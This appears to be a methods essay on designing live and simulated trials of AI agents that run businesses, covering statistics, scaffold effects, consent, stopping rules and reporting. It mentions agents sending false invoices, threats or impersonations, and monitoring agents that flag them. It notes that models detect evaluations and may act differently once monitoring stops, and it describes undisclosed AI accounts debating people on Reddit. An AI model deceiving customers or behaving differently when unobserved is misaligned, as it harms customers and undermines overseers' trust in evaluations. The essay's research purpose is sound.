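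Checking the ranking repeatedly during a trial makes researchers more likely to find a difference that isn't real. If they test for a difference five times and stop as soon as one appears, that risk rises from 5% to about 14%. The plan should fix the number of checks in advance and require stronger evidence at each one than a single test would need.

### Rare large successes

Most new businesses earn little, and a few earn a great deal. Suppose an agent loses $200 on 98% of its businesses and makes $20,000 on the other 2%. It gains $204 per business on average, so running many of them would be profitable. But a trial of 30 businesses has a 55% chance of including no successes, and researchers would then measure an average loss of $200. With exactly one success, they would measure an average gain of $473. They would need about 150 businesses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

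The average is the right figure for an owner who can afford many attempts. The median, a loss of $200, better describes what someone who starts a single business should expect. A report should give both, along with the share of businesses that made a profit, the best and worst results, and the average without the best result, so that readers can see whether one business supplied most of the income.

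An evaluation can also miss rare successes. None of the 15 businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench made a profit, but even if each had an independent 18% chance of making one, all 15 would still fail about one time in 20. Rare successes matter for the safety question because someone could start a hundred agents and keep only the profitable ones.

### Separating the model from its set-up

When a new model arrives with better tools and older accounts, a higher income could come from any of them. A factorial design solves this by testing every combination. This example uses two versions of each of four factors, which makes 16 combinations:

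| Factor | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Older | Newer |
| Tools | Browser and email | The same, plus price checks and an advertising tool |
| Account history | New accounts | Six months of honest use |
| Human help | None | Up to two hours |

Testing models with only one scaffold each can distort estimates of how much scaffolds matter. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 runs of a software-repair benchmark in which 93 of the 111 models had used only one scaffold. Scaffolds seemed to account for 38% of the variation in ability. In the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlapped, the estimate was 14%, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. One company's scaffold gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result, 53%, and GPT-4o one of its worst, 26%. Testing that scaffold with only one of the two models would have given a misleading impression of it.

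Averages can hide a scaffold's large effect on a particular model and benchmark. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested six models with four scaffolds on four safety benchmarks. The scaffold made little difference on average, but it shifted one model's result on one benchmark by 47.5 percentage points.

Each combination also needs several businesses, because results can vary between identical runs. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold lowered GPT-4o's score on 15 customer-service tasks from 67% to 40%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 73% to 87% on a rerun with nothing changed. With one run per combination, researchers could mistake such variation for an effect of the tools.

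The design needs relatively few businesses because each one provides evidence about all four factors. Running four businesses in each of the 16 combinations takes 64 in total, with 32 using each version of each factor. If the results vary as much as Astra's and Fable's did, the trial could detect an average effect of about $97 for any of the four factors. Testing the factors one at a time with the same precision would take about 240 businesses.

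A three-day business costs roughly $583, using the average $183 loss in Make Me a Million-Bench and the $400 of inference in the seven-model trial:

| Design | Businesses | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two models, nothing else varied | 60 | $35,000 |
| Four factors, one at a time | 240 | $140,000 |
| Four factors together | 64 | $37,000 |
| Four factors together, 90 days, inference only | 64 | $768,000 |

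These costs exclude staff time. Kapoor and colleagues spent about eight hours setting up a single agent, though later set-ups should take less. The older accounts also need six months of real use before the trial starts. Buying them would be quicker, but it would usually break the platform's rules, and the researchers couldn't check the reputation that came with them.

Researchers will find it harder to test whether one factor changes the effect of another, such as whether better tools help the newer model more than the older one. The standard error is twice as large as it is for the overall effect of one factor, so the same precision requires four times as many businesses. A trial of 64 businesses could detect only differences of about $194 or more.

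Researchers who only want to compare models can keep everything else the same. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) explains that a scaffold effect shared by all the models cancels out of the comparison. The ranking could be right even if a poor browser lowered every agent's income, but the income figures would still underestimate what an owner with a better browser could earn.

### Experiments on real customers

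Someone who buys a permit report has not agreed to take part in research. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines comments from an unauthorised experiment in which undisclosed AI accounts debated people on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. The experiment ended after users, moderators and Reddit's administrators objected. The paper argues that consent from individuals may not be enough when an experiment can harm a whole community, and suggests consulting the community and disclosing AI authorship.

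*Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025) gives researchers a sequence of options for when individual consent is impossible. They can seek consent from a group, publish a notice, or ask an independent ethics board for a waiver. An online shop can ask buyers for consent at checkout, but it can't ask everyone who sees an advertisement. A reasonable arrangement would combine consent at checkout, a notice on the website and an ethics review before launch.

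Telling customers that an AI runs a shop can change what they buy, since some are curious about AI and others avoid it. If only the agents' shops mention AI, the comparison with human sellers will be unfair. Every shop could display the same notice, saying that it is part of a study of businesses, some run by people and others by AI. Buyers who asked which kind they were dealing with would get an honest answer.

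A person should also check each shop before it opens. In *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), AI agents designed psychology experiments and were technically able to launch them, but the researchers obtained ethics approval and launched the first study, with 288 participants, by hand. A similar check would take little time in a business trial, and researchers could apply it equally to every shop.

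The company that owns the accounts should accept responsibility for what the agent sells. It needs a named contact who can answer complaints, and someone who understands the tax, consumer and privacy rules in the chosen market. Some products need an expert's approval or should be left out of a trial. For example, an error in an energy-code report could delay a building project, while a spelling mistake in a greeting card is easy to fix.

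The researchers should keep refund money in a reserve that the agent can't spend. Otherwise, an agent that spends its whole balance on advertising might be unable to refund customers. They should fund this reserve separately so that it doesn't reduce the business's capital.

Stopping rules work best when someone outside the research team can enforce them. A false invoice, a threat, an impersonation or a request for sensitive data should pause the business immediately. Less serious problems, such as late deliveries, could trigger a pause after a set number of complaints. Kapoor and colleagues recommend a second agent that watches for unusual actions in real time. It could flag the first false invoice before the business agent sent more.

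When researchers have to stop a business, they should still include it in the results. Otherwise, the model that behaved worst could appear to have the fewest problems. They should report the business's balance when it was stopped, the reason, and any refunds or compensation they paid afterwards.

Platforms and their staff deserve consideration too. Kapoor and colleagues ended their rehearsals before submitting anything, to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers, and told Apple about their results four weeks before publishing them. Researchers who find an easy way for agents to send spam or pass an identity check should give the affected company similar warning.

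### Combining simulated and live tests

Live trials are realistic but hard to repeat, partly because a later agent may find descriptions of the earlier trial online. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open-world evaluations cannot cleanly rank models because researchers run them only a few times. Running 30 businesses per model would weaken that objection, but few research groups can afford to run that many for 90 days each.

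Simulations can reduce the number of live businesses an evaluation needs. At GPT-6 Sol's cost of $104 per simulated year, $10,000 pays for about 96 years in Vending-Bench 2, or about 17 three-day live businesses. Researchers could test many combinations of models and tools in a simulation, then run the best few as live businesses. They should also include one or two combinations that did poorly, because testing only the winners can't show whether the simulation ranked the combinations correctly.

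The live results can then improve the simulation. If better tools raise simulated profit by 30% but don't change profit from real buyers, the simulated customers are probably unrealistic. Researchers should write down the simulation's predictions before the live trial, because it is easy to adjust a simulation to match results they have already seen.

Andon Labs has begun to combine the two methods. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* describes the company's "digital clones", which copy a real business into a simulation. Researchers could copy a shop on its tenth day, for example, and let several models continue from the same emails, stock and bank balance. This should make the test seem more realistic to the models, and researchers could repeat it as often as they liked. But all customer behaviour after the tenth day is still invented, so the results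 become less reliable the longer the simulation runs.

Telling agents the truth about the test is probably the best policy in both settings. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that they were evaluating it, partly because capable models increasingly detect evaluations anyway. They argue that an agent that publishes an app has shown it can do so, whether or not it knew about the test. The same is true of an agent that makes a sale to a stranger. But good conduct in a monitored trial doesn't establish that an agent is honest, because it may behave differently once the monitoring stops.

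### What to publish

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for standard reports on AI tests, asks for the plan made before the test, the pilot results, the baselines and any ethics review. An earning trial also needs financial records:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Claim | The wording, main measure and planned number of businesses, with the date of the plan |
| Set-up | Model version, scaffold, instructions, starting money, and the age and history of each account |
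| Human help | Every intervention, with its reason, length and cost, and whether the agent asked for it |
| Market | Products, places, dates, sales channels and what customers knew |
| Income | Payments, refunds, unpaid bills and unsold stock for each business |
| Costs | Advertising, goods, fees, token counts, inference and labour |
| Controls | Results for doing nothing, the script and the people, including the people's experience and hours |
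| Spread | Every result, the average, the median, the share in profit and the uncertainty |
| Conduct | Violations, refused orders, complaints and compensation |
| Changes | Stopped runs, broken tools and departures from the plan |

Researchers should publish the agents' logs with their report, as Bottleneck Labs did with downloadable records of its seven agents. They first need to remove customers' names, addresses and messages, which takes time in a log of millions of tokens. If they can't do this reliably, they could publish the financial records and let outside reviewers read the full logs under a confidentiality agreement.
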